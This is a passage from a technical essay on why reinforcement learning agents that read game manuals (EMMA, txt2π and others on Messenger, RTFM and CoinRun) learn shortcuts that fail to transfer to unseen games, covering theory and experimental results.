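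EMMA receives the same input when the dog is on the left in game 1 as when it is on the right in game 4, so it has to act the same way in both cases. No choice of weights can make it follow the rule "Go to the dog", which would require going left in one case and right in the other. It also cannot follow the "Beware!" rule, which depends on which cell holds the wizard. Practice on game 1 automatically prepares EMMA for any game in which the dog is the enemy.

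### How identity can still get through EMMA

In practice, EMMA meets neither assumption exactly. The value of a sentence may contain information about the entity's name as well as its role. Softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so "dog" contributes a little to the value of "the dog is the enemy". The vector for "enemy" may also contain information about the dog, because BERT computes it from the whole sentence.

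Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much information such vectors contain about neighbouring words. Using sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge", they trained a small classifier to infer a property of one word from the vector of another. With BERT, the other words' vectors strongly encoded whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate. They encoded its gender less reliably, and the classifier was about 75 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The vectors encoded general properties like these better than the identity of the exact word. In Messenger, information about animacy would be enough to distinguish a queen from a ship, but not from a thief.

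The matrix W_v could filter out these traces, and some evidence suggests they do little harm. Hanjie and colleagues also trained a version of EMMA that always receives the correct sentence for each entity, so identity can reach its policy only through the values. This version won 97 per cent of both the training games and the unseen games in stage 1.

The attention weights can also let the policy identify the dog. Suppose the dog's symbol gives a weight of 0.9 to the dog's sentence, while the wizard's symbol gives 0.7 to the wizard's sentence. In game 1, the dog's cell then contains 0.9 goal and 0.1 enemy, and the wizard's cell contains 0.7 enemy and 0.3 goal. In game 4, the dog's cell contains 0.9 enemy and 0.1 goal, and the wizard's contains 0.7 goal and 0.3 enemy. The dog's cell is less evenly mixed in both games, so the policy can again follow the rule "go to the dog". However, "go to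 the cell with more goal in it" still wins both games.

The experiment with gold and traps suggests that EMMA can convey an entity's identity in this way. The manual mentions neither object, so by the equations above, EMMA represents each as a blend of sentences about other entities. Neither movement nor position distinguishes them, because both stand still and they swap places at random between episodes. After some training, EMMA earned more than its previous maximum reward in stage 2. Taking gold and traps equally often would not have achieved this, because the gains and losses would cancel out, so EMMA must have learned to tell them apart. Only the attention weights could have carried the difference, and they could carry the dog's identity too.

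Attention can also retrieve the wrong sentence. If the wizard's symbol retrieves the sentence about the dog, both cells in game 1 look like goals and both in game 4 look like enemies. The policy then has to guess or rely on whatever traces of identity remain. In the standard game, EMMA's attention mostly worked. When Hanjie and colleagues gave it twelve descriptions, one for each entity, the attention weight for every symbol was highest on its own description, even for the six entities whose names EMMA could not have matched to symbols by counting co-occurrences.

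The matching was less reliable under other conditions. With negated descriptions, such as "the mage is not the message", EMMA sometimes failed to match symbols to sentences, and its results varied widely between training runs. A variant called EMMA-S did well in ordinary games but often learned a spurious grounding when the game contained entities that the manual did not describe. EMMA uses softmax to weight the words in a sentence, so more weight on one word means less on the others. EMMA-S scores each word separately, so it can draw on many words at once. Hanjie and colleagues suggest that softmax's sharper selection helps prevent overfitting.

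Nguyen and Lee use EMMA's replacement step in a newer model, LED-WM, but add movement to the query. At each step they compute

D = (unit vector from agent to entity) · (unit vector of the entity's movement),

which is 1 if the entity moves directly away from the agent and −1 if it moves directly towards it. This helps to match a fleeing plane with "the plane going away from you". But the three entities in a stage 2 training game always move in three different ways. When the manual states the movements, movement alone is then enough to find the right sentence, and the model has less need to learn names. If all three entities chase the agent, that method fails.

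This may explain why LED-WM won 96.6 per cent of games with new roles but familiar movements, and only 51.6 per cent when the combinations of movements were also new. Nguyen and Lee suspect that both the single movement pattern and links between identities and roles caused the drop. The high score with new roles suggests that the movement pattern was the main cause.

### Does the criticism fit all earlier methods?

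The phrase "a simple latent layer" fairly describes how Mean-BOS combines its inputs. It also fits the end of txt2π, where all the information about the grid and the text has to pass through one vector of 64 numbers, although the earlier layers are complex. It fits EMMA less well, because EMMA keeps a separate vector for each entity and removes the symbol's embedding from what the policy receives.

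Elsewhere in their paper, Peng and colleagues accurately describe EMMA as a model that uses attention to select relevant text for each entity. Their own concept encoder also replaces each entity with what attention retrieves. They say the major difference is that they add penalties during training to remove irrelevant information, and without these penalties their model performed only about as well as the earlier ones. They also write that existing methods learn the joint representation "implicitly", which is true of EMMA. Its design makes it hard for identity to get through, but its training doesn't penalise the traces that do. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to how researchers train these models than to their architecture.

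Even plain concatenation can transfer, so the claim that such a representation "inevitably" causes spurious correlations is too strong. Zhong and colleagues tested their models on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent reads a document to learn which of three types beats which, then has to fetch the item that beats a monster. All the models did well on new sets of rules, including the one that copies the text vector into every cell.

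Nor does a model have to hide identity in order to generalise. Zhang and colleagues adapted EMMA for a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a game instead of choosing actions. Their version adds the retrieved text to the entity's identity embedding:

input for entity e = identity embedding of e + retrieved text for e.

The later layers therefore have full access to identity. Even so, on the hardest test of Messenger-WM, the model's prediction error was 0.13, close to the 0.12 of a version with perfect information about what each sentence means and which entity it describes. A model without text had an error of 0.19. Predicting a game differs from winning it, so a policy with the same inputs might not behave the same way.

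Results can also vary between training runs of the same design. *Systematic Generalization* (2018) trained networks on questions about very few of the possible pairs of objects in images, then tested them on new pairs. FiLM, a general-purpose network, had an error rate of about 30 per cent in every run. MAC, another general-purpose network, also failed in most runs, but its error rate was only about 0.5 per cent in 3 out of 15.

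Zhang and colleagues saw a similar split in a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can attend to any word of the manual at any point. It predicted new games as well as the team's EMMA-based model in some runs but as badly as the model without text in others, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers suggest that the Transformer's attention mechanism does too little to favour solutions that generalise.

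## Why training on reward can select shortcuts

A design that lets an entity's identity reach the choice of action makes a shortcut possible, but the policy will learn it only if training leads there. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training uses finitely many instances.
2. On those instances, some shortcut earns as much reward as reading the text, or nearly as much.
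3. The joint representation can encode the feature that the shortcut relies on.
4. Optimisation tends to find the shortcut before it finds reading.
5. So the learned policy may rest on the shortcut.

The first premise is plainly true, and theorems support part of the second. The third has experimental support, and the fourth is mostly conjecture.

### Finitely many instances

Every agent trains on finitely many instances, even when a program generates the games, as in RTFM, and the agent rarely meets the same game twice. Variety helps only if it affects the feature that a shortcut exploits. Messenger, for example, shuffles the starting positions and has 2,863 training descriptions, but its episodes contain only 44 role assignments.

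Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits of information, so identifying one of Messenger's 44 training games takes about 5.5 bits, and identifying one of RTFM's 2 million assignments takes about 21. (Messenger's figure is actually nearer 5.3, because Hanjie and colleagues sampled the four single-combination games more often than the rest.) The 44 games use 22 trios of entities, so a policy can get about 4.5 of the 5.5 bits from the grid alone by recognising the trio. It then needs only one more bit from the manual, on average, to tell which of two role assignments applies, and it can get that bit without learning how manuals describe roles in general.

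Twenty-one bits is not much for a neural network either, but RTFM is hard to memorise because there are many answers to store and each comes up rarely. Zhong and colleagues trained on 100 million frames, which is 50 frames per assignment if they are spread evenly over 2 million assignments.

### What it is worth to recognise an instance

Bertran and colleagues worked out why an agent that trains repeatedly on the same instances can gain reward by recognising them. They define an instance as a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns the states, observations and rewards that follow. Chance events have fixed outcomes within an instance, so the same actions always lead to the same result. By this definition, a single Messenger game covers many instances because its positions are shuffled.

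In the environment as a whole, what happens next depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Within a small set of instances, it also depends on which instance the agent is in, and everything the agent has seen so far is evidence about which instance that is. An agent that cannot see the whole state needs this history to infer what is hidden, but it can also use it to identify the instance.

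Bertran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of levers. Suppose there are ten, one of which pays out 60 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. The best general policy always pulls the first lever and wins on 60 per cent of pulls. Now suppose the agent trains on a single instance, in which every sequence of pulls has a fixed outcome. The chance that at least one lever pays at a given point is

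1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.98,

so an agent that memorises which lever pays when can win on about 98 per cent of pulls. If it chose at random among the levers that paid in training, it would pull the best lever only about a fifth of the time and win on about 36 per cent of pulls in a new instance.

Their Lemma 3 states the general result. It compares policies that act on the probabilities of the hidden states with policies that act on the probabilities of being at each point in each training instance. Let V_S(π) be the average return of policy π on the set S of training instances, and V(π) its average return over everything the environment can produce. Then

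max V_S (instance-based policies) ≥ max V_S (state-based policies)

max V (state-based policies) ≥ V (the instance-based policy that is best on S).

Identifying the instance can thus raise the training score, but it cannot beat the best general policy in the environment as a whole. Both lines of the lemma can hold with equality, so memorising is not guaranteed to raise the training score. The lemma also compares only the best possible policies, so it does not show which policy a learning algorithm will find.

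Bertran and colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin at the end of the level. They trained several agents on 500 levels for 256 million frames, and another on unlimited levels.

| Agent | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
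| With that penalty and parts of the image masked | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Average of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The baseline beat the unlimited-level agent on the training levels but lost to it on new ones, a pattern that Lemma 3 allows. On the training levels that both completed, the baseline finished 4.65 frames sooner on average, in episodes of roughly 45 to 50 frames, although this difference varied widely. Bertran and colleagues interpret the baseline's speed as a sign of speed-running, such as taking a running jump because it has learned that there is no hazard at the landing point.

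As a remedy, the researchers divided the 500 levels into ten groups and trained a policy for each group on top of a shared representation. The agent chose its actions using the average of the ten policies, so a shortcut that worked in only one group had little influence. Of the agents trained on 500 levels, this one did best on new levels, but it recovered less than half of the baseline's shortfall.

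In CoinRun, which has no text, memorising a level gives the agent information it could not otherwise have. In Messenger, the manual already supplies the roles, so an agent that uses the text to identify the game can at best match one that reads it, apart from what it gains by memorising chance events. The agent from the opening example came close, winning 94 per cent of its training games, against 96 per cent for a model that always received the correct sentence for each entity. The second premise therefore holds for Messenger, but a near tie in reward does not explain why training would favour the shortcut.

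### Information about the training set and the size of the gap

Bertran and colleagues also give a limit on the generalisation gap. They apply a theorem from Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, which covers learning algorithms in general:

E |V_S(π) − V(π)| ≤ √( (2C² / n) × I(S; π) )

Here n is the number of training instances, and average returns lie between −C/2 and C/2. I(S; π) is the mutual information between the set of training instances and the policy the agent learns from them. It belongs under the square root, as in the version given with the proof. Quadrupling the information therefore doubles the limit, and quadrupling the number of instances halves it if the information stays the same. I(S; π) measures only how much the policy depends on the particular instances, so knowledge the agent would have gained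 from any training set adds nothing to it.

The theorem fits the argument well but barely limits the gap for an agent that memorises. The gap can never exceed C, and the theorem's upper limit reaches C once the policy holds half a nat (about 0.72 bits) per instance. CoinRun has seven actions, so remembering the best first move in a level can take up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The theorem rules out no possible gap for an agent that stores this much. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the mutual information is infinite because a deterministic algorithm learns a continuous result from continuous data.

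There are two further limits. Xu and Raginsky's theorem concerns the absolute value of the average gap, as *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) explains. Bertran and colleagues write the average of the absolute gap, which is larger if positive and negative gaps cancel out. This matters little when nearly all gaps are positive. The second limit matters more for Messenger. The theorem assumes that training and new instances come from the same random process, and in Messenger they don't, so it guarantees nothing there even for a policy that contains little information about its training games.

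### When the observation gives the text away

A policy that ignores the text can also get nearly the maximum reward if the observation usually reveals what the text would add. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on what language can contribute in such cases for robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations.

Let v be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once we know the scene. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) is how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the scene reveals. We can write it in two ways:

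I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term in the second line cannot be negative, so

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Imitation learning minimises the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ), which is high when the policy gives a low probability to the demonstrated action. The lowest loss any policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest possible loss by I(a; ℓ | v), which is at most H(ℓ | v).

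Suppose a kitchen scene goes with two instructions, "put the cup on the shelf" in 95 per cent of demonstrations and "put the cup in the sink" in the other 5 per cent. Then

H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

compared with 1 bit if the two were equally common. A policy that ignores the instruction and chooses the shelf with a probability of 0.95 loses at most 0.29 bits. If people later give the two instructions equally often, its loss rises to about 2.2 bits, and it does the right thing only half the time.

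Over a whole demonstration, the instruction may matter even less. Once the arm is moving towards the shelf, the image shows where the cup is going. If the scene is ambiguous in only 10 of 100 frames, the instruction can lower the average loss by at most 0.029 bits per frame. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, and they assume that frames from tasks with different instructions rarely look alike.

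The derivation is sound, but H(ℓ | v) is only an upper limit, so a high value does not mean that the policy needs the instruction. Ten equally common paraphrases of each instruction would add log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to H(ℓ | v) but would not change which action is right. Collecting more varied wording could therefore raise the limit without reducing the reward from the shortcut.

The result also concerns imitation loss, and reward can behave differently. If a correct choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, always choosing the shelf earns 0.9 points on average, close to the 1 point for following instructions. If ignoring the rare instruction loses 100 points instead, the average falls to −4.05. The instruction contains the same information in both cases, but the shortcut scores nearly as well as following instructions only when the penalty is small.

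In Messenger and RTFM, ignoring the text is a less effective shortcut, because the observation alone does not determine which action is good. Messenger has a different weakness, because a little information from the manual is enough to identify a training game.

### Why a representation would encode the instance

The third premise is only that the joint representation can encode the relevant feature, which the designs of Mean-BOS and txt2π clearly permit. But a network does not learn everything it can encode. If an entity's identity or the background colour does not affect which action is best, it is unclear why training would lead the network to encode it.

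*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) offers an explanation for why training on reward can select shortcuts. Many agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of a situation, meaning the expected return from there on. The critic helps to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The two usually share a representation, so features that help the critic are also available to the actor.

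Their example comes from Ninja, one of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and moving right is the best action in both. But a trained agent took 24 steps to complete one level and 50 to complete the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 points at the end, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1 points. The critic cannot predict this difference from the arrangement, but it can from the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. The background has no effect on the value or the best action, but training the critic puts it into the representation that the critic and policy share.

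The same could happen with a text. Suppose an agent in the dog and wizard games always goes to the dog, with a reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the enemy. A critic that cannot tell the games apart does best by predicting the average, 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.75, while a critic that detects "Beware!" can predict every result exactly. The shared representation may therefore contain the game label before it is useful to the actor. This is an inference, since Raileanu and Fergus did not study games with manuals, but in the txt2π model of Zhong and colleagues, one layer does supply both the part that chooses the action and the part that estimates the value.

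Raileanu and Fergus found several signs of the effect. They trained agents with shared representations on 200 to 10,000 levels. Those trained on more levels scored higher on new ones but predicted values less accurately. This is only a correlation, and the number of levels could drive both trends independently.

Raileanu and Fergus ran a more direct test by giving the critic its own network and training the actor's network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Across Procgen, this agent's score was 162 per cent of PPO's on new levels and 131 per cent on training levels. PPO is a standard algorithm, used here with a shared network. In four games, they also tested one version that added advantage prediction without separating the critic, and another that separated the critic but still trained the actor's network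 to predict values. Both did worse than the full method, which supports their view that learning to predict values harms the actor. They acknowledge having no firm theory of why predicting the advantage helps.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic encode. In Procgen, using separate networks instead of a shared one reduced the information about the current level in the actor's features by 20 per cent and raised it in the critic's by 35 per cent. The actor and critic thus tend towards different features. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights, so their advantage did not come from having more weights.

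Other results from the same study complicate the explanation. Predicting the advantage made no noticeable difference to performance. Two algorithms that deliberately train the actor's features to predict values did well, provided that they used large and diverse batches of experience. Even the separated actor had 37 per cent more information about values than the shared network did. Garcin and colleagues resolve this by splitting what the features Z reveal about the value V, where L is the identity of the level:

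I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

Information about values has two parts. One is useful within any level, such as the fact that being near the coin is good. The other is specific to the levels, such as the link between a black background and a short level. On this account, predicting values is harmful only to the extent that it adds level-specific information. A varied batch helps because it makes level-specific clues less useful.

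Some information about the instance is also unavoidable, so a representation can contain it without any shortcut. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and rejects the defective ones. An overfitted agent might recognise a training level from the number of parts and recall which shape to reject there. But even a perfect inspector rejects more parts on a line with more defects, so its features and actions contain some information about which line it is on.

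### Which rule training finds first

The theorems above don't describe how training proceeds. Lemma 3 compares optimal policies, and the limit on I(a; ℓ | v) compares the lowest possible losses. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their limit that training ends with a policy that uses vision alone, because such a policy is simpler and almost as good. In a follow-up, *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that gradient descent is biased towards this policy when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random weights, but neither paper proves that training favours it.

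Their remedy is to train a policy on vision alone first and then add language. They argue that the loss can still fall at that stage, so the gradient pushes the network to use the instruction. But the loss can also still fall in ordinary training if the policy has settled on vision alone, so by the same reasoning, ordinary training would escape the shortcut too. The order of training may make a difference, but the information limit does not show that it does.

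A small example shows how the premise could be true. In the dog and wizard games, let p again stand for the dog's position (+1 for left, −1 for right) and r for its role (+1 for goal, −1 for enemy). Suppose the policy's score for going left is

s = c·p + u·w·(p × r).

The weight c controls the shortcut "go to the dog". Reading requires two weights, u and w, in successive layers. The probability of going left is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), the goal earns +1 and the enemy −1. If c starts at zero and u and w at 0.01, the gradients of the expected reward are

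- for c: ½ × E[r] = ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25;
- for u, and likewise for w: ½ × 0.01 = 0.005.

At first, the shortcut's weight grows 50 times as fast, even though following the shortcut wins only three quarters of the games. Each of the two reading weights helps little until the other has grown.

If the network received the product p × r as an input with a single weight, the gradient for reading would be 0.5, twice that of the shortcut. Whether training finds the shortcut first therefore depends on how many steps the network needs to compute each rule, as well as on the correlation in the training data. This is one reason architecture can change the outcome.

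Learning from reward adds another difficulty, because the agent learns only from the actions it tries. Once the policy goes to the dog 99 per cent of the time, the gradient for u falls to about 4 per cent of its starting value if w has not changed. The agent rarely touches the wizard, so it seldom discovers that touching it would have won game 4. Many algorithms counter this with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Raileanu and Fergus include one, as do Garcin and colleagues.

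How long a shortcut lasts depends on how much training reward it earns. "Go to the dog" loses a quarter of the training games, so the policy can still gain reward and may eventually learn to read. The "Beware!" rule wins every training game, so once a policy has fully learned it, there is no more training reward to gain and the gradient of the expected reward no longer changes the policy.

### From the premises to the learned policy

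A policy trained on reward may rely on a shortcut, but it does not have to. EMMA, for example, learned to match entities to their descriptions from reward alone, using the same 44 Messenger games as the other models. Even with the same data and architecture, the outcome can depend on the random starting weights, as it did for the Transformer world models of Zhang and colleagues.

By this argument, a shortcut is most likely when there are few role assignments, a simple rule wins in nearly all of them, and the network needs several steps to connect an entity with its description. Messenger with Mean-BOS or txt2π meets all three conditions. RTFM does not meet the first condition, and EMMA's lookup weakens the third.

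## Evidence that shortcuts prevent transfer to unseen games

The Messenger experiments of Hanjie and colleagues are the main evidence that policies learn such shortcuts and lose new games because of them. The team trained six models on 44 games and tested them on 32 others, in which the entities serving as message and goal never had those roles in training. Four of the models are Mean-BOS, txt2π, EMMA and O-Map, a version of EMMA that always receives the correct sentence for each entity. The other two are G-ID, which receives the roles as a list of symbols instead of a manual, and the Bayesian Attention Module (BAM), which matches sentences to entities by counting which words appear alongside which symbols.

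Hanjie and colleagues trained the models for up to 12 hours on stage 1, 48 on stage 2 and 72 on stage 3. They tested the checkpoint of each model that won the most validation games, which also have new role assignments. This choice favours transfer, so overtraining alone doesn't explain the low test scores. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test | Stage 3, training | Stage 3, test |
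|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-ID (list of roles, no text) | 89 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.2 | – | – |
| Mean-BOS | 90 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | – | – |
| txt2π | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| BAM (counts words) | 84 | 66 | 69 | 41 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 22 | 10 |
| O-Map (correct sentence for each entity) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 85 | 80 |

An agent that acts at random wins 7.8 per cent of games in stage 1, 2.1 per cent in stage 2 and 1.6 per cent in stage 3. By that baseline, G-ID and Mean-BOS never learned to play stage 2, and txt2π and BAM never learned to play stage 3, so their low test scores in those stages are not evidence about transfer. Transfer failed most clearly for G-ID, Mean-BOS and txt2π in stage 1 and for txt2π in stage 2. In these cases, the model won about nine in ten or more of its training games but lost most or nearly all of the new ones.

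### What txt2π learned from the manual

txt2π cannot have won its training games by ignoring the manual. The 44 games use only 22 trios of entities, and the same trio with the same movements can have different roles in different games. A policy that ignores the manual has to treat such games alike. In stage 2 it must reach the message and then the goal, so whatever order it chooses for a trio is right for only one role assignment. At best it wins 22 of the 44 games, or half of them, and txt2π won 94 per cent.

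So txt2π used the text, but what it learned from the text did not transfer to new games. The policy may have used the manual only as a label for the game, or it may have learned a separate response to each pairing of entity and role, such as avoiding the dog when the manual makes the dog an enemy. In the second case, it would have had no learned response to a dog with the message. Such a policy understands part of the manual, and it could play well with a new trio of entities as long as each kept a familiar role. Messenger's test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every test game contains unfamiliar pairings. Hanjie and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted to the role assignments they saw in training, which is consistent with either explanation.

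The win rates on single-combination games, where a model can't learn names by counting, show how misleading training performance can be. BAM provides the comparison. Over 1.5 million episodes, it counts how often each word w appears in the manual of a game that contains entity e. From these counts C(w, e) it estimates

P(w | e) = C(w, e) / Σ C(w′, e), where the sum runs over all words w′.

For a sentence z, it multiplies the estimates for all the words to get P(z | e), and picks the entity on the grid that z most probably describes.

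In games whose entities also appear in other combinations, this method assigned over 99 per cent of the training descriptions correctly, and BAM won 97 per cent of those games in stage 1 and 85 per cent in stage 2. In the single-combination games, BAM won only 51 and 22 per cent, whereas EMMA won 87 and 95 per cent and txt2π won 99 and 94 per cent. Only the test games showed that txt2π had learned the words less well than EMMA, because its win rates in the single-combination games were similar or higher.

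### Names that the policy never learned

txt2π probably never learned which symbol each name refers to, since a policy can win the training games without learning it. But that alone would not explain such low scores. In stage 1, the agent has four steps, enough to reach any of the three entities, so an agent that picked one at random and walked to it would win a third of the games. txt2π won only 2.5 per cent and Mean-BOS 6.7 per cent.

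A policy that judges entities by their symbols would do badly when a test game gives those entities new roles. Suppose the mage holds the message in a test game but never held it in training. An agent without the message lost every time it touched the mage in training, so the policy would have learned to avoid the entity it now needs to approach. When the agent starts with the message, the policy would likewise avoid the goal if that entity was never the goal in training.

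An agent can also lose by running out of steps, and Hanjie and colleagues did not report how the lost games ended. If txt2π mostly wandered in the test games, its low scores would suggest confusion rather than a wrong choice of entity. Recording which entity the agent touched would be an easy way to check.

Results from two of the other models support the shortcut explanation. G-ID had no names to learn, yet it also lost most of the new games. BAM could not match the names of all the entities, but its policy mostly receives sentences in place of symbols, and it won 66 per cent of the test games in stage 1. Failing to match some names therefore lowered BAM's win rate by far less than txt2π's fell. BAM's score also makes unfamiliar wording an unlikely cause. The test manuals contain new descriptions, but a model that relies on counts of individual words could still use most of them.

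### Unfamiliar movement and too little exploration

In stage 2, the test games also contain new combinations of movements. O-Map, which never has to match names to symbols, had its win rate fall by 9 percentage points in stage 2 but not at all in stage 1, where nothing moves. EMMA's win rate fell by 10 points in stage 2, so the new movement combinations may explain nearly all of that drop.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of new movements more directly. It divided the task between a manager network, which reads the manual and picks the entity to visit next, and a worker network, which steers the agent there without receiving the manual. When the worker always received the correct target, it won 99.5 per cent of training games and 94.6 per cent of test games in stage 2. Unfamiliar movement therefore lowers a competent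 player's win rate by about 5 points, whereas txt2π's win rate fell by 94 points. txt2π had already failed in stage 1, where the entities do not move.

Poor exploration is a more plausible explanation for some of the other failures. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, which may be why G-ID and Mean-BOS could not learn stage 2. Even EMMA failed to learn stage 2 unless it had trained on stage 1 first, which Hanjie and colleagues attribute to the longer episodes. But txt2π won 94 per cent of its training games, so it found plenty of reward. Poor exploration may still have contributed to its shortcut, for instance if the agent soon stopped touching entities it had learned to avoid. In that case, poor exploration would help explain how the shortcut arose, and the shortcut would still explain the failure to transfer.

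### A test that reverses the training patterns

*SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021), which all three of Messenger's designers co-wrote, describes Messenger's division into training and test games as adversarial. The test games therefore don't resemble a random sample of new games. In terms of the dog and wizard games, the designers set q, the share of new games in which the old pattern holds, to zero. This makes Messenger good for exposing a shortcut but poor for estimating how much the shortcut would hurt performance elsewhere. If the test games had been drawn at random from the 1,320 role assignments, some would have matched the training patterns, and txt2π would probably have won more games.

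*SILG* combines Messenger with four other environments and tests one model design, which uses the same FiLM² layers as txt2π, on all five. In stage 1 of Messenger, the model quickly overfitted to the training roles and won none of the test games in any of five training runs, although it won 89 per cent of the unseen games in the simplest version of RTFM. Zhong and colleagues then added four improvements from earlier work, including BERT and EMMA's attention, and the model won 31 per cent of the Messenger test games. It was no longer systematically wrong, but it still did no better than walking to an entity at random.

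EMMA's attention prevented overfitting in Messenger, but in most of the other environments it made the model too weak to fit even the training games. EMMA builds its representation entirely from the text, which protects it from shortcuts in Messenger, but Zhong and colleagues point out that this is a handicap when the text leaves things out.

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is another benchmark, with a milder test. It puts coloured tiles on the floor of a small grid world. A tile may be a trap, for example, which ends the episode without a reward. The meaning of each colour changes from episode to episode, and a text explains it. The test includes pairings of colour and tile type that never occur in training, along with familiar ones.

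| Policy (success rate, reaching a red ball) | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Concatenation | 96.4% | 92.3% |
| FiLM | 98.6% | 85.5% |
| Attention that assigns sentences to tiles | 97.5% | 94.2% |

The FiLM policy did best in training but worst in the test, below even a policy given no text. Cao and colleagues suspect that it had memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words mean, but they did not test this. The 13-point fall is an average over episodes with and without new pairings, so the loss on new pairings alone must be larger. On a harder task, putting one object next to another, FiLM's success rate barely changed, from 51.8 to 50.8 per cent. But it succeeded only about half the time to begin with, so it may have learned too little from the text for new pairings to hurt it.

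The *BabyAI++* results suggest that shortcuts still hurt transfer when the test isn't designed to make them fail, but much less than in Messenger, and not on every task.

### How well EMMA reads

To test the limits of EMMA's ability to interpret manuals, Hanjie and colleagues changed the manuals of stage 2 test games. EMMA normally wins 85 per cent of these games and BAM wins 41 per cent.

| Change to the manual | EMMA | BAM |
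|---|---|---|
| An extra sentence about an entity that is not in the game | 78% | 36% |
| Names that never appeared in training, in template sentences | 75% | 8.5% |
| One sentence missing | 33% | 17% |

The test with new names is similar to the rewording test for a policy that uses the text as a game label. EMMA did fairly well on it in games with new roles, so it is unlikely to have relied on a label. Much of this success probably comes from BERT, because its vectors for "jet" and "airliner" are already similar before EMMA trains. Hanjie and colleagues report that the pretrained language model was critical to EMMA's success. BAM, which has no counts for words it did not see in training, failed the test.

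When the manual is missing a sentence, a careful reader can still infer the third role from the other two, but EMMA mostly could not. Its low score confirms that it depends on the manual. However, any policy that uses the text might suffer from a missing sentence, so this result does little to distinguish reading from labelling.

Hanjie and colleagues also tested EMMA with negation. They negated one description in a quarter of all episodes, in both training and testing, so EMMA had to infer that entity's role from the other descriptions. In stage 2, EMMA won 88 per cent of training games but 59 per cent of test games, with standard deviations between runs of 8.8 and 33 points respectively.

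Because there were only three runs, we can infer from these figures that every run won at least 75 per cent of its training games and at least one won no more than about 40 per cent of its test games. The negated sentences can't explain this gap on their own, because three quarters of the manuals had none. So in at least one run, EMMA itself learned to win the training games in a way that failed on new ones, which shows that its architecture makes shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

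Wang and colleagues also argue that EMMA never learned to use movement. Messenger is supposed to require an agent to connect descriptions with how entities behave, but EMMA starts in stage 1, where every entity stands still. They argue that it learns there which symbol goes with which name, and they point to its poor results in stage 3, where only movement distinguishes a message from its enemy duplicate. Their argument seems right, and Hanjie and colleagues also write that EMMA struggles to tell descriptions apart by movement. EMMA's success therefore shows that it could use names and roles, but not descriptions of movement. The criticism doesn't weaken the case that txt2π took a shortcut, because txt2π needed only names and roles in stage 1.

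Wang and colleagues also consider stage 3 unsuitable as a test of reading, because the manual alone doesn't contain enough information to win. Their manager chooses its targets before anything has moved, so it can only guess between duplicates, and their system won 13 per cent of the games. But the expert human player won 84 per cent by watching how the entities moved. So stage 3 is a fair test of reading combined with observation, but a poor measure of shortcuts while models can't learn its training games.

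### LED-WM and Dynalang

More recent methods train a model to predict the game, then train a policy on its predictions. One of these, LED-WM (Nguyen and Lee, November 2025), won every test game in stage 1. In stage 2, it won 96.6 per cent of games with familiar movements and 51.6 per cent with new combinations of those movements. In stage 3, it won 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for EMMA.

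The method of Peng and colleagues won 76 per cent of the stage 2 games with new movements, and Nguyen and Lee suspect that it did better because it counteracts the biases in the training games. EMMA, which doesn't use movement to find sentences, also did much better than LED-WM there. (EMMA's test score was 85 per cent. The 95 per cent in Nguyen and Lee's comparison is its training score.)

Unfamiliar movement does little harm to a policy that only has to chase or dodge things, as the worker of Wang and colleagues did. It can do a lot of harm to a policy that has come to rely on movement to tell which sentence applies, as LED-WM seems to have done. In that case the failure also comes from a spurious correlation, though a different one from "the dog is always a goal".

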